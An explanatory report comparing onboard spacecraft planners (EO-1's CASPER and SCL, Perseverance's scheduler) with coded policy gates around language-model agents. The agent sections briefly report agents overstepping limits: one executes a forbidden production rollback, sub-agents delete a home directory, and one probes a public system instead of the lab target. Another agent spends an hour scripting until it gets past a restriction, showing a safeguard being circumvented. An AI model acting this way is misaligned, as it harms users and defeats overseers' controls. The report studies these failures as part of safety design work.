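# Spacecraft planner constraints as a precedent for hard-coded policies on language-model agents

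## What are flight rules and agent policies, and why compare them?

A flight rule is a written operating constraint on a spacecraft. For example, a rule might limit how long an instrument can stay on, or forbid running a rover's motors below a certain temperature. For most of the history of spaceflight, people on Earth applied these rules by checking commands before sending them. Since the 1990s, a few missions have also carried planning software that applies such constraints on board, without a person reviewing each action first.

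Developers of language-model agents now face a similar problem. A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, calling software tools and reading the results, and it can take many steps between human checks. Its developers usually have a written policy on what it may do, and some encode it in ordinary software around the model. The spacecraft practice came first, and a few engineers point to it as a precedent. Its strength as a precedent depends on what proposes the actions in each case and on how many of the dangerous actions people managed to write down in advance.

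### From ground checks to rules on board

A command is a single instruction to a spacecraft, such as "switch on the camera." Operators usually send commands in a command sequence, an ordered list that the spacecraft runs without further contact. Before a sequence is sent, it goes through ground validation, in which people, rule-checking programs and simulators check for commands that would break a flight rule or fail for some other reason.

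Distance explains much of this arrangement. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an article from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's rovers. Nobody can steer a rover live from that far away, so for 28 years human drivers have sketched each route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan for the rover to carry out. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so operators learn of a mistake only after the rover has made it. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and stayed stuck there.

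Contact is also intermittent. *Space AI* (2025) gives limited contact windows as one reason purely manual monitoring of long orbital missions is getting harder. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) lists NASA's criteria for when autonomy is useful, which include when decisions must be made faster than the link allows and when they depend on onboard data too rich to send down in full.

A less obvious drawback of ground validation is that it relies on people's predictions. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on the Curiosity rover. Planners on Earth estimated how long each activity would take and how much energy it would use, added a margin, and fixed the start times. If a motor warmed up early, the rover sat idle until the scheduled time. The paper's comparison of the Curiosity and Mars 2020 systems lists Curiosity's constraints as "honored via ground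 checks".

Perseverance, the newer rover, has had an onboard planner since October 2023. This software chooses and schedules a spacecraft's activities based on goals, the current state and a domain model, which explicitly describes the activities, their preconditions and effects, and the resources they use. The Earth Observing One satellite had earlier flown one for years. Perseverance's ground staff now send a file of activities with predicted durations, energy use and dependencies. The planner schedules them on board, rescheduling about 15 times per sol, or Martian day, and the rover stays within the constraints as it carries them out. On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample failed, and each time the software powered the rover off. That saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, and let the team try again the next sol.

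Engineers still do validation on the ground. Moffi and colleagues count a flight-software simulator and an automated scheduler among the ground tools. The engineers used to check a fixed timetable, and now they check a set of criteria and the program that applies them. Moffi and colleagues also note that the use of automated planning remains more limited onboard than on the ground.

### Agents and their written policies

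An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with certain arguments, for example a refund function with an order number and an amount. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software reads it, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

The policy an agent should follow usually exists in prose written for human staff. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies defence staff work, which is close to the spacecraft case because its obligations are written down and binding before a model is introduced. In much other agent work, the obligations are not set out so clearly in advance.

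The easiest way to apply a policy is to paste it into the prompt, the model's input text. This makes a forbidden tool call less likely but still possible, because nothing checks the call against the policy before the tool runs.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), researchers asked an agent to inspect a failed software deployment and plan a rollback, but explicitly ordered it not to execute one on the production system. After a staged test failed, a tool that would execute the rollback became available. The model, task and tools were the same in every run, but the runs differed in what happened to the order when software condensed the agent's history to save space. The runs shared their early steps and diverged only once the information about the constraint was gone.

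An instruction's wording and position in the prompt also affect whether an agent follows it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers added an instruction to stop an agent from calling tools it did not have. When they phrased it politely and put it at the end of the prompt, the agent followed an earlier, conflicting command instead. The instruction worked only after they moved it up and marked it as taking priority. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, reports a more harmful failure. One participant described several thousand sub-agents that overflowed their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. The study recommends enforcing high-risk constraints in a layer of the system below the prompt.

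The word "guardrail" hides this difference. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a system in which a language model flies drones, and its guardrails are short pieces of text. For example, when code detects that the model is trying to end the mission with a drone still in the air, it inserts a reminder into the prompt. The detection is dependable enough, but the reminder is just another instruction to the model.

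### Four places where a rule can act

An enforced rule must act at some point between goal and effect: inside whatever generates the action, on the generator's output, at a gate just before execution, or in the resource the action would touch.

| Where the rule acts | What happens to a forbidden action | On a spacecraft | Around an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the generator | It never enters a plan | Planner constraints, in the domain model | Training, which changes the odds but guarantees nothing |
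| On the output | A check blocks it while it forms, or rejects it once complete | Ground validation of a sequence | Constrained decoding |
| At a gate before execution | Software denies or alters the request | Condition checks by the executive | Policy-as-code |
| In the resource acted on | The request arrives and has no effect | Fault protection | Tool restrictions |

In spacecraft software, the executive is the layer that turns planned activities into commands and checks conditions as they run. Fault protection is flight software that rejects hazardous commands from any source or puts the spacecraft in a safe state. Constrained decoding blocks every next token (a word or part of one) that would break a formal rule on the output as the model writes. Policy-as-code means writing rules on permitted actions in an executable language, such as Cedar, that ordinary software evaluates outside the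 model.

The table's rows overlap. Constrained decoding happens during generation, so it could be filed under the generator, but it belongs with the output because it filters what the model produces without changing the model. Tool restrictions also work in different ways. An agent with a read-only login can still ask a database to delete a table, but the database will reject the request. Withholding the delete function also prevents the deletion, by leaving the agent no way to request it. Some systems fit several rows. *MENTOR* (2026) masks tokens as the model writes a tool call and also checks the call before it runs. *Agentao* (2026) allows each call, denies it or prompts for confirmation, and also sandboxes shell commands and file access.

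*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) defines a gate with a finite set of action types and a function that returns allow or deny, given the action, its parameters and the context. If the function is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every call, then no text the model produces can cause an action that is outside the set or that the function denies. The paper describes this as a guarantee about authorization, not about the model's behaviour, so an agent can still do damage with permitted actions.

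It is also hard to make the gate check everything an agent does. An agent with a general shell can write a script whose effects don't appear in the call that starts it. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, beneath the tool call, though its evaluation had to exclude policies with no effect that the system can observe. Rules enforced in code can also have flaws. A participant in the practitioner study described a system that restricted an agent from broadcasting messages. The agent wrote scripts for almost an hour until it discovered a flaw that let it get around the restriction.

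Spacecraft engineers have already used this scheme with a learned model proposing the plans. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the waypoints for two Perseverance drives in the rover's own command language. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 telemetry variables, and reviewed the route themselves. Anthropic reports that they made only minor changes, including one because ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. The rover drove 210 metres on one day and 246 on another. The engineers made every check on the model's output, on Earth, with time to spare. Few software agents work under such conditions. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a small neural network chooses actions aboard a miniature satellite. It proposes a gate that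 approves an action if it meets every constraint, substitutes a safe default for a minor violation, and cancels the command for a severe one.

### Who draws the comparison

Practitioners make this comparison openly. Gunndu's *Spacecraft Don't Trust Their Own Code. Neither Should Your AI Agent*, a blog post for programmers, turns four autonomy levels from a European space standard into permission levels in Python. They run from E1, where every action needs a command from Earth, to E4, where the spacecraft plans its own actions toward a goal. The post adds a layer of hard limits above these levels and presents it as the equivalent of fault protection. It includes code but no measurements. One sample limit, meant to block writes to outside systems, checks only whether the target begins with "http", so a target written any other way gets through.

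Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, uses an analogy from aircraft instead: the flight envelope, the range of speed, load and altitude within which an aircraft is safe. At home, he installed a deliberately vulnerable web application in an isolated lab and asked an agent to map its weak points. He had not told the agent which copy he meant, and it probed the public one on the internet. He fixed the problem with a coded limit on the addresses the agent could reach.

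Academic writers more often start from dependability engineering, the discipline behind aircraft control and nuclear shutdown systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach at length in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, beginning with commercial aircraft, which must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is roughly even. Showing that an aircraft meets the requirement by testing alone would therefore take about 10⁹ hours, or some 115,000 years. Engineers need less testing because they also study the design. If they have good grounds to believe it contains few or no faults, *n* hours without failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more.

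Bloomfield and Rushby hold that this option is unavailable for learned components, whose inner workings emerge from training and are hard to understand in detail. They propose instead to place little trust in the component and add a simpler guard that checks its actions at runtime and intervenes when a check fails. The guard can be conventional software that uses a domain model written by people, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. The system's safety then depends far more on the guard than on the learned component. They note that engineers earlier handled off-the-shelf software of uncertain pedigree in much the same way.

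The argument holds only if the guard has a reliable picture of the current state as well as a model of how the world works. This is easy to provide for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system tracks its position. It is harder for a self-driving car, because the guard needs the locations of pedestrians, and finding them may again require machine learning. A flight rule about battery charge resembles the airspace case, as does an agent policy about the size of a payment, because the amount appears in the tool call. A policy against misleading customers looks more like the pedestrian case. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that guards add complexity and may introduce failures of their own. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announced a related study, which examines whether talk of AI guardrails is too simple and draws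 on safety engineering for more specific controls.

Several searches of the preprint literature found no paper that compares a planner's flight rules with the policies on a language-model agent. The closest match is a sentence in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, where Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) write that fault detection, isolation and recovery techniques from space robotics "provide precedent for structured recovery pipelines, yet remain domain-specific". That sentence concerns recovery after a fault, not rules inside a planner. Other work instead puts language models on spacecraft. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), for example, recommends that the model make proposals, deterministic tools check their physical feasibility, and flight software or ground operators authorize them, under safety classes that people fixed beforehand.

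### A pattern to copy, or evidence that it works

Calling the spacecraft practice a precedent may mean only that its design is worth copying. That claim is easy to accept, and agent researchers already copy a closely related design, the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified controller can take over from a capable but unverified one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority without claiming to verify it.

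Saying that the older systems' record gives reason to expect a copy to work is a bigger claim than saying their design can be copied. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice from language models, separates the two claims. It cites Simplex-style designs as a "conceptual precedent" for treating a model as untrusted, but states that it does not inherit their formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason for this caution, which is that agents fail through deviations in probabilistic reasoning and breaches of protocol, whereas the older methods dealt with broken hardware and explicit logic errors.

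In Bloomfield and Rushby's statistical analysis, failure-free operating hours increase confidence in future operation only if the future resembles the past. They list software updates and a changed environment among the things that can invalidate this inference. Perseverance's good record with its planner is evidence about scheduling a rover, but a coding agent is a different system in a different environment, so the record can't be used to quantify the reliability of a gate around the agent.

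Evidence of how well agent policies work has to come from studies of agents, and the results vary widely. In 1,000 randomized simulation trials, Qin and colleagues' governance layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions. In the defence study, combining three kinds of check cut successful attacks to zero with no false positives observed, but using only one or two kinds let a substantial share of attacks through. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own gates, and treats this as a reason to measure enforcement mechanisms rather than assume that they help.

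## How does a spacecraft planner enforce a flight rule?

Engineers at JPL and their partners put flight rules inside an onboard planner on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite that NASA launched in November 2000 to test new imaging instruments. Their software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), the software began as a six-month demonstration, later became the mission's primary operations system and flew for over a dozen years. The engineers published several of their rules and some of the code, so a reader can trace a rule from the operations manual to the instrument.

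EO-1 had about eight ten-minute contacts with the ground per day. Between contacts, the software had to run, without human supervision, a mission that had cost over $100 million.

### From a goal to a command

*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues) describes the layers of the onboard software from the top down. CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) is the onboard planner and works on a scale of tens of minutes. SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) is the executive and works on a scale of seconds. Below both is the flight software, which already operated the satellite before the experiment and includes fault protection.

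*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) uses Mount Etna as an example. Staff on the ground send up a list of places to monitor, which become goals for the planner, CASPER. For each goal, CASPER schedules the activities that an image requires, such as pointing the satellite, calibrating the instruments and recording data. A week of about 100 observations contains roughly 7,800 activities. CASPER hands the activities to SCL, which runs scripts that expand them into commands. The satellite then photographs the volcano with Hyperion, an imager that records 220 spectral bands, and software on board searches the image for fresh lava. If it finds any, it sends CASPER a new goal to image the volcano again.

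CASPER plans that new goal with the same domain model it uses for goals from Earth. SCL still checks the resulting activities, and fault protection still checks SCL's commands.

A small component called the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge sits between SCL and the flight software. It takes messages from the autonomy software and issues the matching spacecraft commands. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, explains that ground staff can order the bridge to block all of those commands, or to shut down part or all of the autonomy software. The bridge does not check whether a command is safe, but it is the autonomy software's only route to the spacecraft, so one switch cuts that software off while commands from the ground still get through. The bridge also reports whether the route is open and counts the commands it handles, so ground staff can confirm that the switch worked.

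Once a command from SCL crosses the bridge, the flight software treats it exactly like one from the ground, so the engineers did not have to write new fault protection for the planner. They also ran the autonomy software on a second processor that belonged to the satellite's data recorder, rather than on the main computer.

### How CASPER repairs a plan

In CASPER's domain model, a large activity is made up of smaller ones. From the model and the latest readings, the planner predicts how each state and resource will change over time. A constraint is a property that must hold throughout a valid plan. For example, the activities running at any time *t* must not draw more power in total than the spacecraft has available:

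*p*₁(*t*) + *p*₂(*t*) + … ≤ *P*(*t*)

Suppose two observations overlap for ten minutes, one drawing 60 watts and the other 50, when the spacecraft can supply only 100. Together they need 110 watts, so CASPER records a conflict over those ten minutes. Each type of conflict has a set of repair methods. CASPER can move an activity, add one, remove one, break one into more detailed activities, or replace detailed activities with a more abstract one. Here it might delete one of the two observations, and it would then have to choose which.

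CASPER repairs one conflict at a time, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to choose among the possible changes. It evaluates the plan again after each change, because a repair can cause a new conflict. For instance, moving an observation to a later time might make it overlap with a downlink. CASPER continues until no conflicts remain. Chien and colleagues call this technique iterative repair. It is a form of local search, meaning that the planner modifies its current plan instead of comparing every possible plan, so it can drop an observation that a longer search would have saved.

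Memory limited how far ahead CASPER could apply its detailed rules. Planning a full week command by command would have taken about 224 megabytes, and CASPER had 32. It therefore planned in detail only about six hours ahead and kept later observations in abstract form, without checking all the interactions among their commands. On Monday, a plan for Thursday could look free of conflicts because CASPER had not yet filled in the details that might conflict.

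CASPER also repairs the plan while it is running. Instruments on EO-1 often recorded for several seconds longer than planned, which left fewer free blocks on the recorder than CASPER had predicted. SCL sent CASPER the actual number, CASPER replaced its prediction, and any later activity that no longer fitted became a conflict to repair. But shortly before an activity starts, CASPER locks it and sends it to SCL, and can no longer reschedule it. If the state changes after that, SCL has to catch the problem.

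### The 19-minute rule in every layer

Hyperion, one of the EO-1 satellite's two main imagers, may stay on for at most 19 minutes because it heats up in use. The other, the Advanced Land Imager, has a limit of 60 minutes. The engineers found both limits in EO-1's formal operations procedures and encoded them for the planner and executive. Cichy and colleagues show how the safeguards work for two hazards, overheating and exposure to the sun.

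| Who or what applies the rule | Instruments overheat from staying on too long | Instruments face the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations team | Finds the turn-off command after each turn-on command and verifies that the gap is within the limit | Verifies the satellite's orientation for periods when the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Expands the observation into a turn-on and a turn-off that are within the limit | Plans manoeuvres only for times when the covers are closed |
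| SCL | Monitors the time the instrument has been on and commands it off if that is too long | Blocks manoeuvre scripts while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down if it stays on too long | Puts the spacecraft in safe mode if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

If an observation turns Hyperion on at 12:00, the operations team can check the rule by looking in the command sequence for a turn-off command no later than 12:19. In CASPER, the rule is part of the activity itself. The domain model defines an observation with both commands and a maximum separation between them, so the planner schedules the two together rather than adding the turn-off afterward.

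SCL's version of the rule handles a correct plan that does not run as expected. If the turn-off command failed, the plan would still contain a legal 19-minute gap while the real instrument stayed on. It tracks how long the instrument has been on and issues its own turn-off command when the limit passes.

The time limit exists to control temperature, which the flight software can also check directly. Tran and colleagues describe fault protection that monitors Hyperion's temperature and starts shutdown commands when it exceeds the maximum. A time limit is convenient for planning hours ahead, but it assumes a typical rate of heating. A temperature limit still works if the instrument heats faster than usual.

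The rules against exposure to the sun also become more specific at lower levels. CASPER forbids every manoeuvre with the covers open, even though most would presumably never bring the sun into view. This rule is simple to encode and restricts the mission little, since the covers need to be open only while the instruments point at the Earth. Fault protection acts only if the covers are open and the spacecraft points near the sun. It can also abort a pointing command that would turn the instruments toward the sun. By the time fault protection acts, the satellite is close to a real hazard, and entering safe mode interrupts the mission until ground staff have assessed the situation.

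Cichy and colleagues kept the upper layers strict even though fault protection was meant to cover all potentially hazardous situations. The team accepted that fault protection was not foolproof and wanted the planner never to command the spacecraft into a hazard. Not every rule appears in all four rows, however. Tran and colleagues report that the engineers built each safeguard they could with reasonable effort, so some hazards have fewer checks than others.

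### From a planner constraint to an executive check

When engineers write the same rule separately for the planner and the executive, they may update one copy and forget the other. The EO-1 engineers avoided part of this problem by generating SCL checks automatically from CASPER's domain model for certain types of constraint. If an activity in the model used a resource, the generator produced a check that enough of the resource was available. If an activity required a particular state, the generator produced a check of that state, and if activities had to run in order, it produced a script that ran them in that order.

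The satellite's data recorder gives an example with simple arithmetic. It can hold at most 63 files. In CASPER's model, the activity that starts a recording reserves the number of new files it will create, which the code calls `wfl`, against the total number of files on the recorder, `wrmtotfl`. From that reservation the generator produced a condition that SCL must verify before the recording starts:

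`wrmtotfl + wfl <= 63`

When 60 files are stored, SCL blocks a recording that needs 4 more because the total would exceed the limit of 63. A recording that needs only 3 can go ahead, since reaching the limit exactly is allowed.

CASPER applies the same limit earlier, using a predicted file count. If it expects 60 files at the planned start time, it detects the conflict in advance and can repair it in several ways. For instance, it might move the recording to after the next downlink, since EO-1 almost always reformatted the recorder straight after sending its data down. The generated check is useful when the prediction is wrong. Suppose CASPER expected 58 files and approved a recording that would add 4, for a total of 62, but the recorder actually holds 60 at the start time. Although the plan was valid according to the prediction, SCL refuses the recording because it uses the current count.

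The executive has fewer ways to respond than the planner. It has a detailed record of the current state but generally no model of future states, so it cannot search for a better time. It can wait for a required state, retry a critical command that failed, or give up. If a command never takes effect, the expected change never appears in SCL's database, and CASPER may respond by changing the rest of the plan.

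SCL also makes checks that duplicate fault protection. Before sending a command, it checks that the spacecraft is in a suitable state, has enough power to avoid a low-voltage alarm, and will keep a safe battery margin. After sending it, SCL checks that the flight software received the command and, later, that the command had its expected effect. These checks use telemetry that arrives four times per second.

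Automatic translation is a convenient way to keep a generated script consistent with the domain model, but its main weakness is that it also copies any mistake in the model. The published code for calibrating Hyperion shows both. In the domain model, calibration requires the recorder to be in record mode, the instrument's cover to be in a certain position, and the stop command to follow the start command by a set duration. The generated script allows five seconds to verify the recorder mode and cover position, starts the instrument, waits for the set duration and stops it. A comment in the code and the paper's text both give the required cover position as open, but the model and the generated check use "closed". Either the explanation or the code is wrong, at least as printed, and comparing the model with the script would not reveal which, because they contain the same value.

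### MAPGEN, with people editing the plan

NASA had already used a planner on the ground to enforce flight rules. For most of the Mars Exploration Rovers mission, which landed Spirit and Opportunity in 2004, staff built their plans in a program called MAPGEN. It combined an existing planning tool, APGen, with the Europa2 planner from NASA's Ames Research Center, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Staff entered the constraints through a separate editor.

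People decided what the rovers should do, and MAPGEN enforced flight rules while they edited the plan. If a rule forbids two activities from overlapping and someone on the science team drags one onto the other, the software can move one of them so that they no longer overlap. The person sees the effect of the rule immediately. A process that checks only finished plans might not catch the mistake until hours later, when many other decisions depend on it.

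MAPGEN stopped enforcing flight rules once the plan left Earth. The rover received commands but carried no copy of the planner to adjust them if an activity ran late. In 2007 engineers proposed putting CASPER on the rovers, along with AEGIS, a program that selects targets for a rover's instruments. The project approved AEGIS but rejected CASPER. Engineers also considered an onboard scheduler for Curiosity, but the mission did not adopt one.

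### The Mars 2020 planner

Perseverance's onboard planner, in use since 5 October 2023, is what Gaines and colleagues call a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It considers activities one at a time in order of priority and adds each one only if it fits. CASPER, by contrast, starts with a plan that contains conflicts and repairs them.

For each activity, the planner first finds the time intervals that satisfy the activity's constraints. It then checks whether the rover can be awake at those times and whether any necessary heating fits. If it can schedule all of this, it accepts the activity and does not move or delete it for the rest of the scheduling run. If it can't, it leaves the activity out and goes on to the next.

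Rover motors must reach a safe temperature before they move. The planner enforces this flight rule by adding heating to the schedule. Each drive or arm movement needs preheating, then maintenance heating while it runs. Preheating takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, when the rover is colder, and two activities that use the same heating zone can share some of the heating. The planner therefore has to account for how much heating an activity will need at a given time, rather than only check whether the motors are warm enough.

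A planner that does not backtrack can drop useful activities even when every rule holds. Suppose a drive has priority over a photograph and could start at 11:00 or 14:00, but the photograph must happen at 11:00. If the planner puts the drive at 11:00, it drops the photograph. Moving the drive to 14:00 would make room for both, but the planner does not revisit its choice. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators sometimes expected the software to make smarter choices about energy. Staff learned instead that about nine times out of ten an activity would start as early as they had allowed.

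The engineers accepted this limitation because the rover's computer is slow and has other work to do. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, put its speed at about 133 million instructions per second, roughly a fiftieth of a modern phone's. Without backtracking, a scheduling run should take less than 30 seconds, with a hard estimate of 60. The engineers also proved that the scheduler always finishes by showing that each part of it works on a bounded amount of input. They replaced a numerical search in one heating calculation with a lookup table, partly to guarantee this. A repair loop is not automatically bounded in this way, because each repair may create more work.

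The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time, and when a timer runs out. Between these runs, a simpler program checks the schedule once per second. It can start the next activity early if the current one ends early and the next one's requirements are met, or delay the next activity if the current one runs long. A throttle limits how often the planner runs so that other flight software has enough processor time.

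Strictly enforcing the heating rule made the planner drop some activities unnecessarily. If the rover was colder than predicted, preheating could take so long that an activity no longer fitted in its permitted window. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a workaround for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The ground software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner. This uses extra energy, but the planner is less likely to drop the activity that scientists wanted.

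By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols, running 10,688 scheduling cycles and 11,864 activities that staff had requested. Chien reports very few anomalies in flight. The team had not returned to fixed timetables for normal planning, but still used them around solar conjunction, when the sun interferes with communication between Earth and Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues add that safe mode and flight-software updates also require fixed timetables. These counts show that the planner is dependable in regular use, but they don't measure how many rule violations it prevented.

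Chien's figures are the latest available for the planner. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover was still working in February 2026, when it twice located itself on a map made from orbit. In meetings between 21 January and 12 February, NASA reviewed a proposal to extend the mission (NASA, 2026).

### What the planner guarantees

When CASPER finishes with no conflicts, its plan satisfies every constraint in its domain model at every point in the predicted timeline, provided the planner's code is correct. This guarantee covers only the level of detail that CASPER has planned so far. A similar guarantee holds for the activities that Perseverance's planner accepts.

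Even if the planner follows every rule in its model, the spacecraft can still start a recording that does not fit on the recorder. If an engineer typed 73 instead of 63 as the file limit, CASPER would produce plans that allowed up to 73 files, and the generated check in SCL would allow them too. If nobody entered a limit, neither layer would limit the number of files. If the limit was correct but the recorder reported the wrong file count, SCL would add correctly to that count and could still start a recording that did not fit.

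Tran and colleagues report that incorrect spacecraft models were the most common source of anomalies on EO-1. Perseverance has had a related problem with its predictions. As of March 2025, its engineers were using three power models that they had not reconciled, so a schedule could satisfy the energy limit in one model and appear impossible in another. Workarounds in the heating software also reduced safety margins, sometimes below zero, in ways that operators could not see.

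Many flight rules also remain outside the software. Shortly before Perseverance landed in 2021, the ground system had automated checks for about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, and Hazelrig and colleagues call the checking "heavily manual". This figure covers ground checks, not the rules the onboard planner enforces today. The planner mainly manages constraints on timing, energy, heating and which activities may run together. For other rules, the mission still relies on how people write the command sequences, on simulation before uplink and on protections elsewhere in the flight software.

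When Cichy and colleagues planned their tests for EO-1, they set out to verify that CASPER's plans agreed with the models and that SCL issued no command that broke a constraint. They treated whether the models described the real spacecraft accurately and contained enough rules to keep it safe as a separate question that needed its own evidence.

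## How did engineers test whether the encoded rules were right?

Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* uses "verification" for checking that software matches its specification and "validation" for checking that it meets its requirements and the goals behind them. A planner that correctly applies a wrong limit can pass verification, because it still matches its domain model. The EO-1 engineers therefore needed evidence from outside the model, and they had plenty because people had already been operating the satellite for about three years.

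### Where the rules came from

The engineers built the model one goal at a time, starting with simple goals such as calibrating an instrument and moving on to observations, downlinks and pointing. Cichy and colleagues report that, for each goal, the engineers read past operations documents to find the activities involved, then looked for constraints on those activities. They took limits such as Hyperion's 19 minutes from the formal procedures. They took timing rules from the operations team's spreadsheets, such as how long to wait after a ground station picks up the satellite's signal before starting a downlink.

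The engineers also read the documentation for the satellite's fault monitors, which compare readings with thresholds and can trigger a protective response. They reasoned that acceptable operations should never set off a monitor, so each monitor implied a constraint that the planner should satisfy.

Next, the engineers gave CASPER old science requests and compared its commands with the ones ground staff had sent. For example, staff might always have closed a cover before turning the satellite, while CASPER started the turn first. Even if CASPER's plan satisfied every rule in its model, the different order would suggest that a rule was missing. The engineers compared telemetry in the same way, and could play recorded telemetry into a ground copy of the software so that it responded to effects that had occurred on board. They needed several rounds of comparison and correction before the model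 matched the records.

This method finds a missing constraint only if the constraint affected some past sequence. Two reviews were broader. In one, spacecraft engineers and operators went through the models together line by line, looking for wrong parameters and assumptions. In the other, experts on each subsystem, such as power or the data recorder, studied the commands that the autonomy software could issue and listed ways the software might harm the satellite. This let them identify dangers that no past sequence had come near. Their review led to the layered safeguards against overheating and exposure to the sun.

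The documents themselves had gaps. In November 2003, when CASPER first commanded an image, the data recorder switched off near the end. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that finding the cause took two and a half weeks. The processor had been so busy that a routine memory-checking task went more than eight seconds without running, which triggered a fault response that cut the recorder's power. The available documentation did not mention this response, so the engineers discovered it only by reading the flight code. They then changed the response to record an error message instead.

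### Choosing tests from 68 billion combinations

Each test of the EO-1 software covered seven simulated days. Cichy and colleagues list 22 parameters for the satellite's initial state, such as the position of a cover, and 14 for the mission scenario, such as when a ground station comes into view. Even if each parameter had only one normal value and one failure value, there would be

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

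combinations. At two hours per test, a single computer would need more than 15 million years to run them all. NASA's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* counts two more scenario parameters, which makes the total four times larger.

The engineers started from a typical mission and varied it. Reviews had established, for example, that the satellite would take at most five images before a downlink, because the recorder could hold no more. The engineers then gave each parameter five values: a normal one, the two ends of its acceptable range, and two extremes.

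Changing one of 38 parameters at a time requires 153 tests. Testing every combination of values for every pair of parameters separately would require 17,575, and the team estimated that it had time for about 2,400. NASA describes a plan to cover the pairs in fewer than 100 tests. This is possible because each test sets all 38 parameters and so covers 703 pairs of values. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

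The engineers added random tests, in which about 95% of values fell within the acceptable range, and others that favoured extreme values. The simulator could change the satellite's state partway through a test without any command, to imitate a fault or an event outside CASPER's model.

In the first six months, the automated test system ran more than six years of simulated operations. Before a version of the software could fly, it had to run without an identified failure for one simulated year on desktop computers, one month on boards with the flight operating system, and one week on testbeds with the flight software. The required runs were shorter on the more realistic testbeds because those could not run faster than real time. The desktop computers were fast enough to exercise the model thoroughly, but engineers could learn little about timing from them.

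Cichy and colleagues directed most of their testing effort at safety. They considered a missed image unfortunate but tolerable, and a danger to the satellite unacceptable. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it meant they searched less hard for rules that were too strict.

Chien and colleagues report that exhaustively testing later versions took months and found little, so the engineers began testing mainly what they had changed. They had also paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better testbeds, the last of which took a year to become fully functional. Even these were less realistic than the testbeds of a major NASA mission.

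### A safety monitor written separately

On the faster testbeds, a simulator evaluated each simulated week by checking the timing, states and resources of every activity against CASPER's own model. These checks could catch a planner that broke its rules or an executive that carried out a plan incorrectly, but they could not catch a wrong limit in the model, because the simulator used the same limit.

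The engineers therefore wrote a second program, the safety monitor, without knowledge of the CASPER or SCL models. The monitor read only the spacecraft commands that the software issued, not the plans, and passed them to a set of state machines, which are simple programs that move between a few fixed conditions as commands arrive. For example, a state machine for the Hyperion limit could move from "off" to "on" at a turn-on command, start a clock, and report a violation if 19 minutes passed without a turn-off command. The team treated every violation the monitor found as a high-priority defect.

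The monitor was independent of the models, but its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews as the models' rules. A correctly written monitor would catch a mistyped limit in CASPER's model, but it would lack any limit the reviewers didn't know about.

A separately developed simulator on the flight testbeds offered some protection against such omissions. It represented parts of the satellite that neither CASPER nor SCL modelled, so engineers could see a command's bad effects even if no rule prohibited it. But its usefulness depended on how accurately it represented the hardware.

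### Authority in stages

The engineers did not hand over the satellite as soon as the software passed its ground tests. Cichy and colleagues list the steps by which it gained control:

| Date | What the software did on EO-1 |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Analysed images for cloud |
| May 2003 | Tested the route for commands to the flight software |
| July 2003 | Ran command sequences that CASPER had generated on the ground |
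| August 2003 | Arrived on board in full |
| October 2003 | Commanded a calibration image and a downlink |
| January 2004 | Commanded a science observation |
| April 2004 | Analysed an image and commanded a follow-up observation |

NASA dates the first successful follow-up slightly earlier, to 17 March 2004, when cloud analysis of an image of Great Sand Dunes led the software to choose Port-au-Prince as its next target.

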